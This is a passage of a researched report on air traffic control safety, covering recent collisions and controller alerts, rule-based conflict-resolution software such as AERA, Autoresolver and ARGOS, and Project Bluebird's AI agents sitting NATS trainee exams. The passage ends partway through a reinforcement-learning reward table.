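| Ground receivers, 2023–25 | TCAS instructions to climb or descend within 10 miles of the airport | About 15 a month |
| FAA risk-detection software, 2021–24 | A helicopter and an aeroplane within 1 mile and 400 feet | 390 a month |
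| Radar records, 2018–25 | A helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an arriving or departing aeroplane | 5.6 a month |

At 5.6 a month, aircraft would have passed within 500 feet of each other about 470 times in the seven years before the collision. The FAA's software also produced 874 preliminary reports of risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, because they mostly checked for rule violations, and visual separation allows aircraft to pass that close.

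This makes Washington a poor example of the long tail. Although the collision was unique, the encounter that led to it was routine, and a program that ranked places by their number of close passes would have picked out the spot. Tower staff identified that part of the river as a hotspot and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but met resistance within the FAA. In 2023 the approach control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour, and its manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political".

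By 14 March 2025 the FAA had responded to the accident by removing the section of Route 4 near the airport from its charts and barring the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. It also reduced the arrival rate. In October 2025 the approach control centre began limited use of software that spaces out arrivals, which it had left switched off for at least ten years. The FAA expected the software to be in full use by March 2026.

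The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA, and testified to Congress about the report on 12 February (NTSB, 2026). The recommendations include retraining controllers on the limits of visual separation, fitting ACAS X, detecting radio messages that block each other, and giving pilots a display of nearby traffic with an audible alarm. Another is to make the tower's conflict alert show how serious a conflict is. By the time of the report, the FAA had taken steps that reduced the number of dangerous encounters near Reagan National, but these did not change the alert.

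### Do frequent alerts make controllers ignore them?

In the half-hour before the Washington collision, the tower's conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. At least five separate alerts sounded in the last 18 minutes. Conflict alert often warns about pairs of aircraft that need no action, partly because it projects their paths as straight lines, and controllers at Reagan National said the alerts were common there. People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

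*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) is the main field study. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and recorded whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the pair lost separation. If false alerts taught controllers to ignore alerts, controllers at facilities with more false alerts should have responded to true ones more slowly or not at all.

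Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but higher false-alert rates were not associated with more missed or slower responses to true alerts, or with more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, which suggests they were finding conflicts themselves and using the alert as a check.

The study covered en route control, where controllers usually have minutes to deal with a conflict, so its findings may not apply to an airport tower. It was also too small to reliably detect a rare lapse. About 263 of its alerts were true, and if false alarms led controllers to miss one true alert in 1,000, the sample would have had less than a one-in-four chance of including even one such miss.

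American estimates of the share of alerts that are nuisances vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated it at 62% for en route centres and 44% for airport and approach control. The NTSB cites 81–87% from a 2007 report by some of the same researchers, who studied 607 alerts. In that report, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts in airport and approach control. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Adding those cases to the 44% gives about 81%, and doing the same with the en route figure gives about 87%. The higher estimates therefore seem to include alerts about real conflicts that the controller was already dealing with.

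*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which experts judged 313 to be false. It warns that controllers may start to ignore such a system, especially if several kinds of alarm sound the same. This is plausible but would be almost impossible to measure with only two true alerts. Controllers there could also use other tools, which worked properly, to anticipate conflicts.

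In the laboratory, people do respond less to unreliable alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watched for traffic conflicts while doing a task similar to flying. As the share of false alerts rose, they complied less often and did better at the other task. Controllers can check an alert against the radar display and their well-practised mental picture of the traffic, which may explain why Wickens's team found no such effect.

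The Washington controller responded about six seconds after the alert started, as soon as he had finished an exchange with another helicopter. He asked a question, and the answer reassured him. FAA procedures required controllers who recognised unsafe proximity to warn the pilots at once and, if possible, suggest a manoeuvre to avoid the other aircraft, using the word "immediately". The alert did not help him recognise the danger, because it looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or were already separating. A separate sound for the most serious conflicts would probably help more than a general reduction in false alerts, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented this collision with 26 seconds left.

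### Would full automation have prevented the collisions?

The conflict at Überlingen was an easy one for software. Two airliners in steady cruise were due to cross at the same height, with no storm, emergency or unusual request. A conflict probe could have found the problem when the controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, nine minutes before the collision, provided it had the Tupolev's flight plan. A program would not have been distracted by the Airbus, and could have sent an instruction without a telephone. Working decision support would probably have been enough too, since a flashing alert on the controller's screen at 21:33 would have given him time to move either aircraft.

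However, the technicians were working on the computers that a fully automated system would have needed, and they had cut the automatic link between radar positions and flight plans. An automated centre would have had to run the night's traffic on a separate system or hand it to people, who would have been out of practice. If it had continued with reduced data, it might have made the same mistake as the controller, and no controller in Karlsruhe could have challenged its decision.

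Even if software had replaced the controller, the Tupolev's pilots could have received contradictory commands from the software and TCAS. The ground software would need to receive TCAS's instructions to the pilots immediately and stop issuing any that conflicted with them. As a safeguard, it could be limited to issuing turns once a conflict is less than about a minute away, because TCAS gives only vertical instructions. The priority rule that ICAO adopted would still be necessary, and it would have prevented this collision without any new software if both crews had followed it.

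Whether automation would have prevented the Washington collision depends on the rules its designers gave it. A program that followed the procedures of January 2025 could have asked the helicopter's crew whether they saw the jet, accepted the answer and approved visual separation, as the controller did. Unlike him, it might have detected that the crew's reply did not repeat the instruction to pass behind the jet, which would have left 15 seconds to try again.

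A program that always kept helicopters and airliners at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically would almost certainly have prevented the collision. It would also have had to intervene often, because the FAA's software was already finding about 13 pairs a day within 1 mile and 400 feet, all of which would have broken the stricter rule. Delaying 13 helicopters a day seems manageable at an airport with more than 800 scheduled take-offs and landings. Ordering airliners to break off landings instead would cause more disruption, since each would return to crowded airspace at low height. Human controllers could have applied the same rule, and the FAA reduced the risk within weeks by removing the helicopter route.

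Automation would have removed one source of danger at Reagan National, the habit of fitting in more traffic by relying on favours from pilots. The airport's operations manager described a "make it work" attitude among controllers who were pushing the limits of the rules. Software would not bend a rule because departures were queuing. But managers under pressure to fit in more flights could still change the rule, and the software would then apply the smaller margin every time.

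## Rule-based programs that separate aircraft themselves: AERA, NASA's Autoresolver and Maastricht

Since the 1970s, engineers have been designing software that would keep aircraft apart without a controller approving each instruction. The technical case for full automation rests mostly on three systems: AERA (an American plan of the 1980s), NASA's Autoresolver, and ARGOS (a prototype at Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht). All three follow rules that engineers wrote, unlike software that learns to control traffic. They leave some situations to people, so the case for them depends partly on whether a person can take over in time.

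### AERA and control by exception

The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) described Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), in which a computer would forecast flights 10 to 30 minutes ahead across several sectors. It would look for conflicts, work out how to remove them, and send the instructions to pilots by data link or synthetic voice. Controllers would manage the system and step in when the computer prompted them or a pilot asked, which the FAA called "control by exception".

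Flights from New York's LaGuardia to Washington showed what the FAA hoped to gain. Controllers had kept them at 16,000–17,000 feet, below the 24,000–26,000 feet that suited the aircraft, so they burned 7–8% more fuel. The restriction kept them clear of other departures climbing out of New York, but the two streams would have come into conflict only about 1% of the time, or 3% at peak periods. Controllers lacked the time to coordinate each flight with neighbouring sectors, so they restricted all of them. A computer could check every flight and keep only the few that needed it at low altitude.

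AERA's planners intended software to handle routine traffic and left aerial refuelling, formation flights, fuel dumping, parachute jumping and emergencies to people. In bad weather, a pilot could ask for room to steer around storms, and the computer would approve the request if the larger area was free of other traffic. If it was not, the computer would offer an alternative, and a controller would negotiate if the pilot refused it.

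The FAA required that no failure should endanger an aircraft or leave a controller with an impossible task. The software would try to give every flight at least ten minutes free of conflicts, so that people or backup computers had time to react. A separate program would watch for conflicts that the main one missed, show the controller a solution, and send it to the pilots if the controller did nothing. Other sites would store emergency instructions in case a whole centre failed.

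The planners also asked whether people could monitor a process they barely took part in. They thought this "should not be a major problem", because controllers would still handle the occasional conflict and review the flow of traffic. They cited no experiment to support this claim, which was the weakest part of the plan.

### RAND's alternative: shared control

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined the plan for the FAA in the same year. In *Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson et al., 1981), RAND disputed the goal of turning controllers into system managers. It expected AERA to cause serious problems for safety and efficiency, and doubted that it would deliver the promised productivity. RAND proposed "shared control", in which people would keep the main responsibility for traffic and use a set of automated aids. Each aid would work independently, so the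 FAA could introduce them one at a time, and the early ones would be useful before the later ones arrived.

Both plans were gradual. The FAA also wanted to put parts of AERA into service early, including a version that would plan instructions for a controller to approve. Under RAND's shared control, a controller would stay in practice by making decisions every day, while under AERA that practice would shrink with each stage. The drawback of RAND's approach is that the number of aircraft a controller can follow would still limit traffic, though good aids would raise the limit.

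### Why the Advanced Automation System was cut back

MITRE developed AERA in three stages. AERA 1 would detect conflicts and let controllers test changes, AERA 2 would suggest solutions, and AERA 3 would issue them without a controller's approval. The software needed new computers, which the FAA planned to buy under the Advanced Automation System. That programme would also replace controllers' displays and merge some 180 approach control facilities into about 23 larger centres. *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), a memoir by an engineer who worked on AERA at MITRE, quotes the 1985 schedule, which planned AERA 1 for 1993 and the other two stages by 2000.

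The programme never got that far. According to GAO, its estimated cost tripled from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and the FAA expected delays of eight years or more. In 1994 the FAA cancelled the most ambitious parts and kept a simpler replacement for the en route displays. Nelson blames Congress and poor management. MITRE's analysts had predicted in 1987 that the programme would cost far more than the FAA's budget allowed, and Nelson recalls that their estimate was close to the later figure.

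Nelson's team also found that airlines and their passengers would gain enough from better routes to outweigh the costs, but the FAA itself would save nothing. Maintenance would cost more because each sector would have three large screens with their own processors instead of one main display. Nelson adds that colleagues still disagree about what went wrong.

None of these reasons concerns rare events. AERA 3 never controlled traffic, so its cancellation is not evidence of how software would handle an emergency. In *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, Domogala suggests that the planners forgot about backup. That is unfair, because the 1981 plan covers backup arrangements at length. The article also dates the project to the aftermath of the controllers' strike of August 1981, but the FAA's concept document is dated 24 March that year.

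The conflict probe was the only part of AERA that Nelson knew to be in service by 2011. In practice the United States followed RAND's approach, though mostly because the other programme collapsed. MITRE continued to study the idea. Klein's *The Human Air Traffic Management Role in a Highly Automated Air Traffic System* describes research from 2010 onwards into combining automated separation with flow management.

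### How NASA's Autoresolver chooses a manoeuvre

In 2001 Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, proposed a design for increasing airspace capacity that became known as the Advanced Airspace Concept. He argued that if traffic doubles, the number of pairs of aircraft that could conflict roughly quadruples, and that dividing the sky into ever smaller sectors stops helping because controllers spend their time passing flights to one another. Dwyer and Landry compared several ways of dividing responsibility for separation and also concluded that only automation seemed able to expand capacity as far as planners wanted.

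The Autoresolver is the part of the design that solves conflicts predicted about three to 20 minutes ahead. Rules based on controllers' practice determine which aircraft to move and which manoeuvres to try, such as a turn, a change of height or a change of speed. For each manoeuvre, the software computes the complete new trajectory from the aircraft's performance and the wind, then checks it against all other traffic. If the manoeuvre would cause a new conflict, the software adjusts it and tries again. It then picks the successful manoeuvre that causes the least delay.

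In the example from the section on conflict probes, aircraft B would reach the crossing point 6 miles behind aircraft A and pass 4.2 miles from A. B can pass behind A by bending its route to the left, or ahead of A with a larger bend to the right. Either way, B is furthest from its original route when it is level with the crossing point, and it rejoins that route 86 miles later.

| Change to B's flight | Closest distance to A | Delay to B |
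|---|---|---|
| Pass 4 miles to the left | 7.0 miles | 1 second |
| Pass 19 miles to the right | 6.8 miles | 31 seconds |
| Slow by 25 knots until the crossing | 7.4 miles | 35 seconds |

The left turn is by far the most efficient. If a third aircraft blocks it, the software chooses the right turn, unless a change of height is more efficient. A controller could reach the same answer for one pair of aircraft, but would struggle to compare every option for several pairs at once. If a pilot turns back with a sick passenger, the Autoresolver can clear a path as it would for any other change of route, provided that a person or another system enters the new route.

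### A second program to check the first

Erzberger backed up the Autoresolver with an independent program called TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), which searches for conflicts due within two or three minutes. It uses simpler forecasts and issues simple instructions, such as a heading or a height, to separate the aircraft without regard to delay. If the Autoresolver contains a programming error, or a pilot does not follow its instructions, TSAFE should still catch the conflict. TCAS remains on board as a last resort.

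A shared cause of failure could let many more conflicts past both the Autoresolver and TSAFE. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Autoresolver meets 4,000 conflicts a day and fails to solve one in 1,000, which leaves four. If TSAFE misses one in 100 of those, a conflict gets past both programs about once every 25 days. But if a tenth of the Autoresolver's failures have a cause that also disables TSAFE, such as false position data, this happens about every two days. Different code does not help if both programs receive the same wrong height from an aircraft's transponder, which TCAS also uses.

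### Simulations at two and three times normal traffic

Thomas Prevot, Jeffrey Homola and colleagues tested these ideas with controllers in a simulator at Ames. One experiment compared controllers resolving conflicts by hand, controllers helped by the software, and the software working alone, at normal, double and triple traffic. Controllers coped at normal levels. Automation's advantage increased with traffic, and at triple traffic resolving conflicts by hand was no longer practical.

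In later simulations at two and three times normal traffic, the software handled routine conflicts while controllers supervised. The researchers also tested how people and software responded to conflicts that appeared with very little time left. Routine traffic ran smoothly with a tolerable workload, but the late conflicts were much harder, and some ended in a loss of separation.

This is good evidence that rules can separate heavy traffic while aircraft do roughly what the software expects. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, since the researchers chose the events and the controllers knew that something might happen. Controllers who had supervised the same software for five uneventful years would probably react more slowly. The National Research Council's panel had asked in 1998 for studies of how to estimate real response times from simulations in which people expect a surprise.

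### ARGOS: software for the simple traffic

Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. Its managers objected to the usual approach of automating one function after another, because controllers then pass through a stage in which software makes most of the decisions and they only watch, which people do badly. Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) proposes skipping that stage by automating fully in a limited setting and then expanding it. Software would separate the "basic" traffic, and controllers would handle the complex traffic with the software's advice.

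ARGOS (ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System) began as an idea for running the centre between 1 and 3 in the morning. Under its main rules, it sends each flight straight to the point where it leaves the airspace, lets it climb as early and descend as late as possible, and keeps it clear of other traffic. The required distance between aircraft grows with the look-ahead time. In 2019 it was 5 miles for the present moment and 6.5 miles for eight minutes ahead. Hendrickx's post-pandemic slides in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* give 8 miles for eight minutes ahead.

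The change matters because, with the forecast errors assumed in the section on conflict probes, a pair predicted to pass 6.5 miles apart in eight minutes has about a 13% chance of passing less than 5 miles apart, compared with about 1% for a pair predicted to pass 8 miles apart. ARGOS could correct many of the bad forecasts later, but each correction would require another instruction to a pilot.

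The designers also added ways to check ARGOS's work. After it sends a new height, the aircraft transmits the height its crew has selected, and the software compares the two. That would catch some of the misunderstandings that a controller now catches by listening to the pilot's reply. Early versions also had to display reasons, such as why a flight was not yet climbing. According to Hendrickx, automation would shift legal liability from negligence by individual controllers to defects in the product, and so towards the organisation and the manufacturer.

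In 2026 ARGOS still appears to have been in development, with no published record of it separating live traffic without a controller's approval. Hendrickx shows version 2.19 of the prototype. Eurocontrol's undated *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would suggest the best solutions and carry them out alone "under certain conditions", such as at night. Momberger Airport Information (2024) reported in December that Maastricht and the Delft University of Technology were still developing digital "colleagues" to manage parts of the traffic.

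Maastricht has achieved its recent results without full automation. The centre handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (Eurocontrol, 2026), and in the summer of 2026 it more than halved its delays with about the same traffic as a year earlier (Orban, 2026). It also plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, according to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC reports strong performance in 2025*.

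### Which cases are hard?

Dividing the work between software and people requires a way to tell easy traffic from hard. Maastricht has trained a model to classify flights as basic or complex, but a flight can change category without warning. Flight 1549 was a routine departure until it struck a flock of geese, so no classifier would have assigned it to a person at take-off. The software has to detect such changes, and the first sign may be a radio call that is hard to understand.

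Limiting automation to quiet hours avoids much of this, because a surprise would affect fewer aircraft. But technicians also choose quiet nights to work on the computers, as they did at Überlingen. Maastricht would have to put controllers back in charge during maintenance, which means having them in the building.

Aircraft handled by the controller and aircraft handled by the software also have to avoid each other. If a controller takes charge of an aircraft under AERA, the software stops issuing solutions for it and the controller becomes responsible for separating it from everything else. A sector with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs that could conflict. A controller who takes one aircraft becomes responsible for 14 of those pairs, and one who takes five becomes responsible for 60, more than half. The arrangement therefore works best when few flights need a controller, and worst in a thunderstorm,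 when many need one at once.

de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a Delft dissertation, is about this way of dividing work by flight instead of by function. The alternative to AERA's rule is to let the software move its own aircraft out of the way of the controller's. That would spare the controller most of the mixed pairs, but the software would need to know what the controller intended to do next.

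### Taking over in time

According to the National Research Council's panel, safety after a failure depends on how far the time available exceeds the time a person needs to respond. More traffic reduces the time available and increases the time needed. For example, if a controller needs ten seconds per aircraft to understand a sector that software has been running, doubling the number of aircraft doubles that time.

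| Aircraft in the sector | Pairs to consider | Time to look at each aircraft once |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (about normal) | 105 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | 5 minutes |
| 45 | 990 | 7.5 minutes |

AERA's ten conflict-free minutes would be enough in all three cases. The last two or three minutes before a conflict, which Erzberger assigned to TSAFE, would barely be enough in normal traffic. The panel also warned against planning around the median response time, because half of controllers take longer and the slowest may take much longer.

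The same problem appeared in a 1971 experiment by the FAA and NASA, in which controllers at Ames guided simulated aircraft that could fly a route precisely and arrive on time. Radio messages fell by more than half, and the controllers could handle about 25% more aircraft. But at the higher traffic levels they found it harder to deal with emergencies and to restore order afterwards. If automation is meant to handle more traffic than people can manage, the fallback has to be other software or a way to reduce the traffic before people take over.

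### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of practice

The best-known argument against leaving people the hard cases is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they get less practice because the software does the everyday work. People are also poor at watching for rare faults over long periods. Automatic control can compensate for a fault until it no longer can, so the operator learns of it late.

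One of her ironies is that an automated system may perform well for years by relying on skills that later supervisors will never acquire, because its first supervisors are usually experts who learned to do the work by hand. A successful ten-year trial of ARGOS with today's controllers would therefore not show how it would work with people who had trained alongside it.

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a tool that detected conflicts in simulated traffic. It improved their performance and reduced their workload while it worked properly. When it missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at finding that conflict than when they had no tool. This result counts against some decision support as well as full automation, because the controllers were still in charge and had come to rely on the tool.

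Evidence on how skills fade comes mostly from pilots. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If controllers are similar, they would still remember how to issue a turn but might be slower to see which aircraft needed one.

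*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a much later design study, still treats these ironies as unsolved. It proposes that the automation should alert the operator when it becomes less able to cope, instead of leaving the operator to notice.

### The replies from automation's supporters

Supporters can answer that controllers take over from one another several times a shift, so they could also take over from a program. A relieving controller studies the screen, hears a short briefing and accepts a sector full of aircraft. A program could give the same briefing, and Maastricht's planners claim that ARGOS will be able to bring a controller "back in the loop". The comparison holds for planned handovers but is weaker for emergencies, because controllers do not usually relieve one another during an emergency, and the outgoing controller understands the traffic well enough to know what to mention.

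They can also point to simulator training. Engine failures are so rare that many airline pilots never have one in service, yet pilots handle them well because they practise regularly. Hendrickx lists extra simulator time as a benefit of automation, and mentions that Maastricht used intensive training to keep its controllers competent when traffic collapsed during the pandemic. But training works best for emergencies that somebody can describe beforehand, and the National Research Council acknowledged that controllers would have to prepare for an "open-ended set of circumstances", many of which might never occur.

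The 1998 panel gave a better reply, though it opposed full automation of risky decisions. It recommended that designers not make recovery depend on skills that are likely to fade. This rules out a system that hands a conflict to a bored supervisor with two minutes left, but allows one in which a second program separates the aircraft at once and a person then decides where they should go. That division would suit many emergencies, because the person would provide judgement and conversation without having to work out geometry quickly.

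The panel's other recommendation on skills was to let controllers choose how much to automate as their workload changes. A controller could then work some traffic by hand each day to stay in practice, though this would reduce the staff savings. The panel found that nobody had measured how quickly controllers' skills decline, so it is unknown how much practice is enough.

Maastricht could answer some of the other questions before ARGOS controls any aircraft. A shadow trial over a year of real traffic would show how many flights that ARGOS classed as basic later needed a person, and how many minutes' warning that person would have had.

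## Project Bluebird: AI agents that sit the trainee controller's tests

Engineers on Project Bluebird, a British research project, have also written programs to keep aircraft apart, and test them with the exams that NATS gives its trainee controllers. The programs, which the project calls agents, receive simulated traffic and choose the instructions without a controller approving them.

More than 40 people from NATS, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter have worked on Project Bluebird, which is funded by NATS and the government's research funding agency. The project's original goal, according to its early documentation, was an AI system that would control a section of airspace in live trials. NATS now describes a more modest aim of building agents that could help controllers and perhaps advise them.

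### A simulated copy of London's airspace

The agents practise in a digital twin of the high-altitude airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages from Swanwick. NATS supplied records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather and the instructions that controllers gave. A researcher can give an agent one sector or several, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft reaches the agent's sector, the twin switches from replaying its flight to simulating it, because the real aircraft was following a different controller's instructions.

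Two aircraft of the same type rarely climb or descend alike, and *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* explains how the simulation reproduces this variation. The twin keeps the energy equations of the BADA performance model, which rule out physically impossible climbs, but replaces the model's fixed figures for speed, thrust and drag with values that vary between flights. It reduces recorded flights to an average profile plus a few typical deviations, and estimates how often each combination of deviations occurs. It then draws a combination at random for each simulated flight, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one exact climb.

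Agents also have only a wind forecast, while the aircraft fly through the actual wind. A simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a realistic delay, and researchers can make the pilot misunderstand an instruction.

To check the model, the researchers compared simulated descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in this airspace, with recorded ones kept out of the training data. They chose descents because they are the hardest flights to model. When they ranked both sets from shortest to longest, the times differed by about 32 seconds on average. In a second check, using a week of traffic from July 2019, the twin's average forecast of the rate of descent was off by 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute would still put an aircraft 1,000 feet from its predicted height in under two minutes, so an agent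 has to leave room for such errors, as controllers do.

The twin offers less practice with rare events. At the start of 2026, researchers still had to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and intrusions into the airspace by hand, though they planned to automate this. They had also used language models to turn written descriptions into traffic scenarios.

### Hawk, Falcon and the exam

Bluebird's first two candidates are Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree that engineers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. One set of its rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising height sooner. Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each flight as a series of points and heights, tries many random variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and concentrates its next attempts around the best ones.

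NATS's trainees start with a five-month course. They handle about 30 practice exercises in Medway, a fictional sector, while somebody else plays the pilots. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted the course for AI agents during a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, as they describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Agents can run the practice exercises as often as their developers like. The exam consists of three other half-hour exercises, which the college keeps hidden from its trainees and the project kept hidden from its agents.

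An instructor watches each run, writes a report and marks each skill on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considers all the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor can forgive a small isolated slip but will probably not forgive a repeated one.

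For these exercises, the digital twin copies the college's simulator instead of randomly varying how aircraft climb, so that the conflicts the instructors designed occur as planned. The agents therefore probably faced more predictable aircraft than a working controller does.

Carvell and colleagues also tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is well above chance, though two instructors could still differ about the same run. They marked agents as consistently as they marked people.

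| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (accurate, timely instructions) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (handing aircraft on as agreed) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

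Neither agent has passed, though Hawk came close in August. Hawk's improvement may be partly specific to the exam, because the second round appears to have used the same three exercises as the first, and by then its developers had read the assessors' detailed reports on them.

### Processing speed or poor technique?

Richard Cannon, who leads NATS's research on AI and digital twins, said of the first failures that "the real issue was processing power, not the agent's method and logic". He was speaking in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with an exercise running in real time. That agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork.

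The assessors' comments support only part of this. Cannon did not name the agent, but his description fits Hawk better than Falcon, because Falcon passed coordination. In January the assessor wrote that Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture, and three aircraft missed their exit heights for the sector. Planning only a short way ahead could cause both faults.

However, Hawk's developers fixed them by changing its rules to make it find conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft left at the right height. Faster code may have helped Hawk to look further ahead, but Carvell and colleagues credit the revised rules. Processing speed is also a poor explanation for Hawk's second failure on safety, seven months after the first.

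### Keeping aircraft apart without another instruction

Both agents failed on safety because they had not *ensured* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing further. Hawk's assessment listed six such failures and one unsafe instruction. However, the assessor recorded no loss of separation by Falcon and wrote that Hawk had maintained separation throughout.

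For example, suppose an aircraft at 20,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and another will cross its path at 30,000 in eight minutes. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 4,000 feet above the other aircraft when they cross. But if it is heavy and climbs at only 1,250 feet a minute, it will reach 30,000 feet just as the other arrives. A trainee learns to clear it to 29,000 feet first, and higher once the two have passed. The direct climb would usually work, and a program that counted losses of separation would then record no error.

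This habit partly solves the problem of rare situations, because it protects against many causes without anybody having to list them. The aircraft stay apart even if the climb is slow, the radio fails, the pilot is distracted or the controller collapses. They would also stay apart for a while if the controlling software stopped, so the habit is a useful fallback. It does not cover every case, since an aircraft that loses cabin pressure may dive through the height of the one below it. Still, it is the skill in the exam that matters most for rare events, and both agents lacked it.

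A third Bluebird agent, Mallard, has this protection built in. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule-based planner that tests every plan in the twin before issuing any instruction. Mallard simulates the next hour with normal conditions, different winds and slow pilots, and also checks what would happen if all communication stopped for 15 minutes. It accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in every case. Otherwise, it picks another manoeuvre from a list that controllers helped to write, then simulates the whole sector again in case the change has caused a new conflict.

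Mallard makes this quicker by using fixed satellite-guided lanes, 3.5 miles to each side of a route's centre line. If two aircraft approach head-on and both move to the lane on their left, they pass 7 miles apart. The design depends on airspace with such lanes, and it protects only against the kinds of trouble that its designers simulate. So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and controllers who reviewed its plans found them similar to their own reasoning, but it has not yet been tested on the exam.

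### Why the examiners are human

Developers of self-driving cars test their software on large numbers of computer-generated scenarios. Carvell and colleagues argue that air traffic control also needs human examiners, because good controlling is hard to quantify. Their results support this, since both agents would have received perfect safety scores if judged only on the number of lost separations.

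Their case is weaker for the skill of controlling. Falcon's routes were efficient but did not follow the orderly, repeatable patterns that trainees learn, and it got lower marks than Hawk. Familiar patterns help while people share the work, because a controller who has to take over can understand the traffic faster. In a fully automated sector, marking routes the same way could penalise a better solution because a person would not have thought of it.

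Human examiners also can't watch enough traffic to see rare failures. Each agent's exam lasted 90 minutes. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy could cover some 1,200 hours of traffic in a day. Once instructors have described a fault, engineers can often write a test for it and run it on thousands of generated scenarios. Mallard's 15-minute check does this for ensured separation. Bluebird's researchers plan to use the assessors' reports in this way to design better numerical measures.

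### What the exam does not cover

In every exercise, an instructor has included conflicts in which one aircraft catches up with another, crosses its path or meets it head-on. Unusual events happen only if somebody scripts them. The exam also covers less than the course it comes from, because Carvell and colleagues left out communication and several other tasks. Some of the omitted tasks played a part in real emergencies and collisions.

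| Task outside the agents' exam | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Handling an aircraft without a working transponder | American Airlines Flight 77, 11 September 2001 |
| Resolving a conflict by talking to neighbouring units | Überlingen, 2002, when Karlsruhe's controllers could not reach Zurich |
| Deciding which radio message to send first | Überlingen, when one controller was working two frequencies |
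| Checking that a pilot's reply matches the instruction | Washington, 2025, when the helicopter's crew missed the words telling them to pass behind the jet |

In the twin, aircraft that should have no transponder still have one, instructions go out as text from a fixed list, and several can go out at once. Developers can switch off the wind if their agent is not ready for it. These simplifications are reasonable for a first exam, and human trainees who pass it still have several more stages of training ahead. A pass would show that an agent could handle a beginner's ordinary traffic, but it would show very little about how the agent would handle emergencies.

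Any program that can operate the simulator can sit the exam, so a general-purpose AI model could too. Testing one would be useful because the published results are more than a year old and come from a decision tree and an optimiser. The exam would not test whether the model understands unexpected requests from pilots, though, because the pilots in the exercises never make any.

### An agent that learns by trial and error

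Bluebird's researchers have also built an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. This agent did not sit the exam in either round. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues tested it on much simpler traffic in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Two Boeing 757s cross an artificial sector at 30,000 feet, and the agent has to keep them on their routes and at least 5 miles apart for half an hour.

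Every six seconds the agent receives ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn it would need to reach the next point on its route, the turn to the point after that, its distance from the middle of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The agent can turn either aircraft left or right by 10 degrees, or do nothing. If it chooses the same turn seven times in a row, the software combines the choices into one instruction to turn 70 degrees.

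Most of the score consists of penalties. The table works out some of them from the published formulas.

| Situation | Penalty per six-second step |
|---|---|
| One aircraft is 2 miles off its route | 0.11 |
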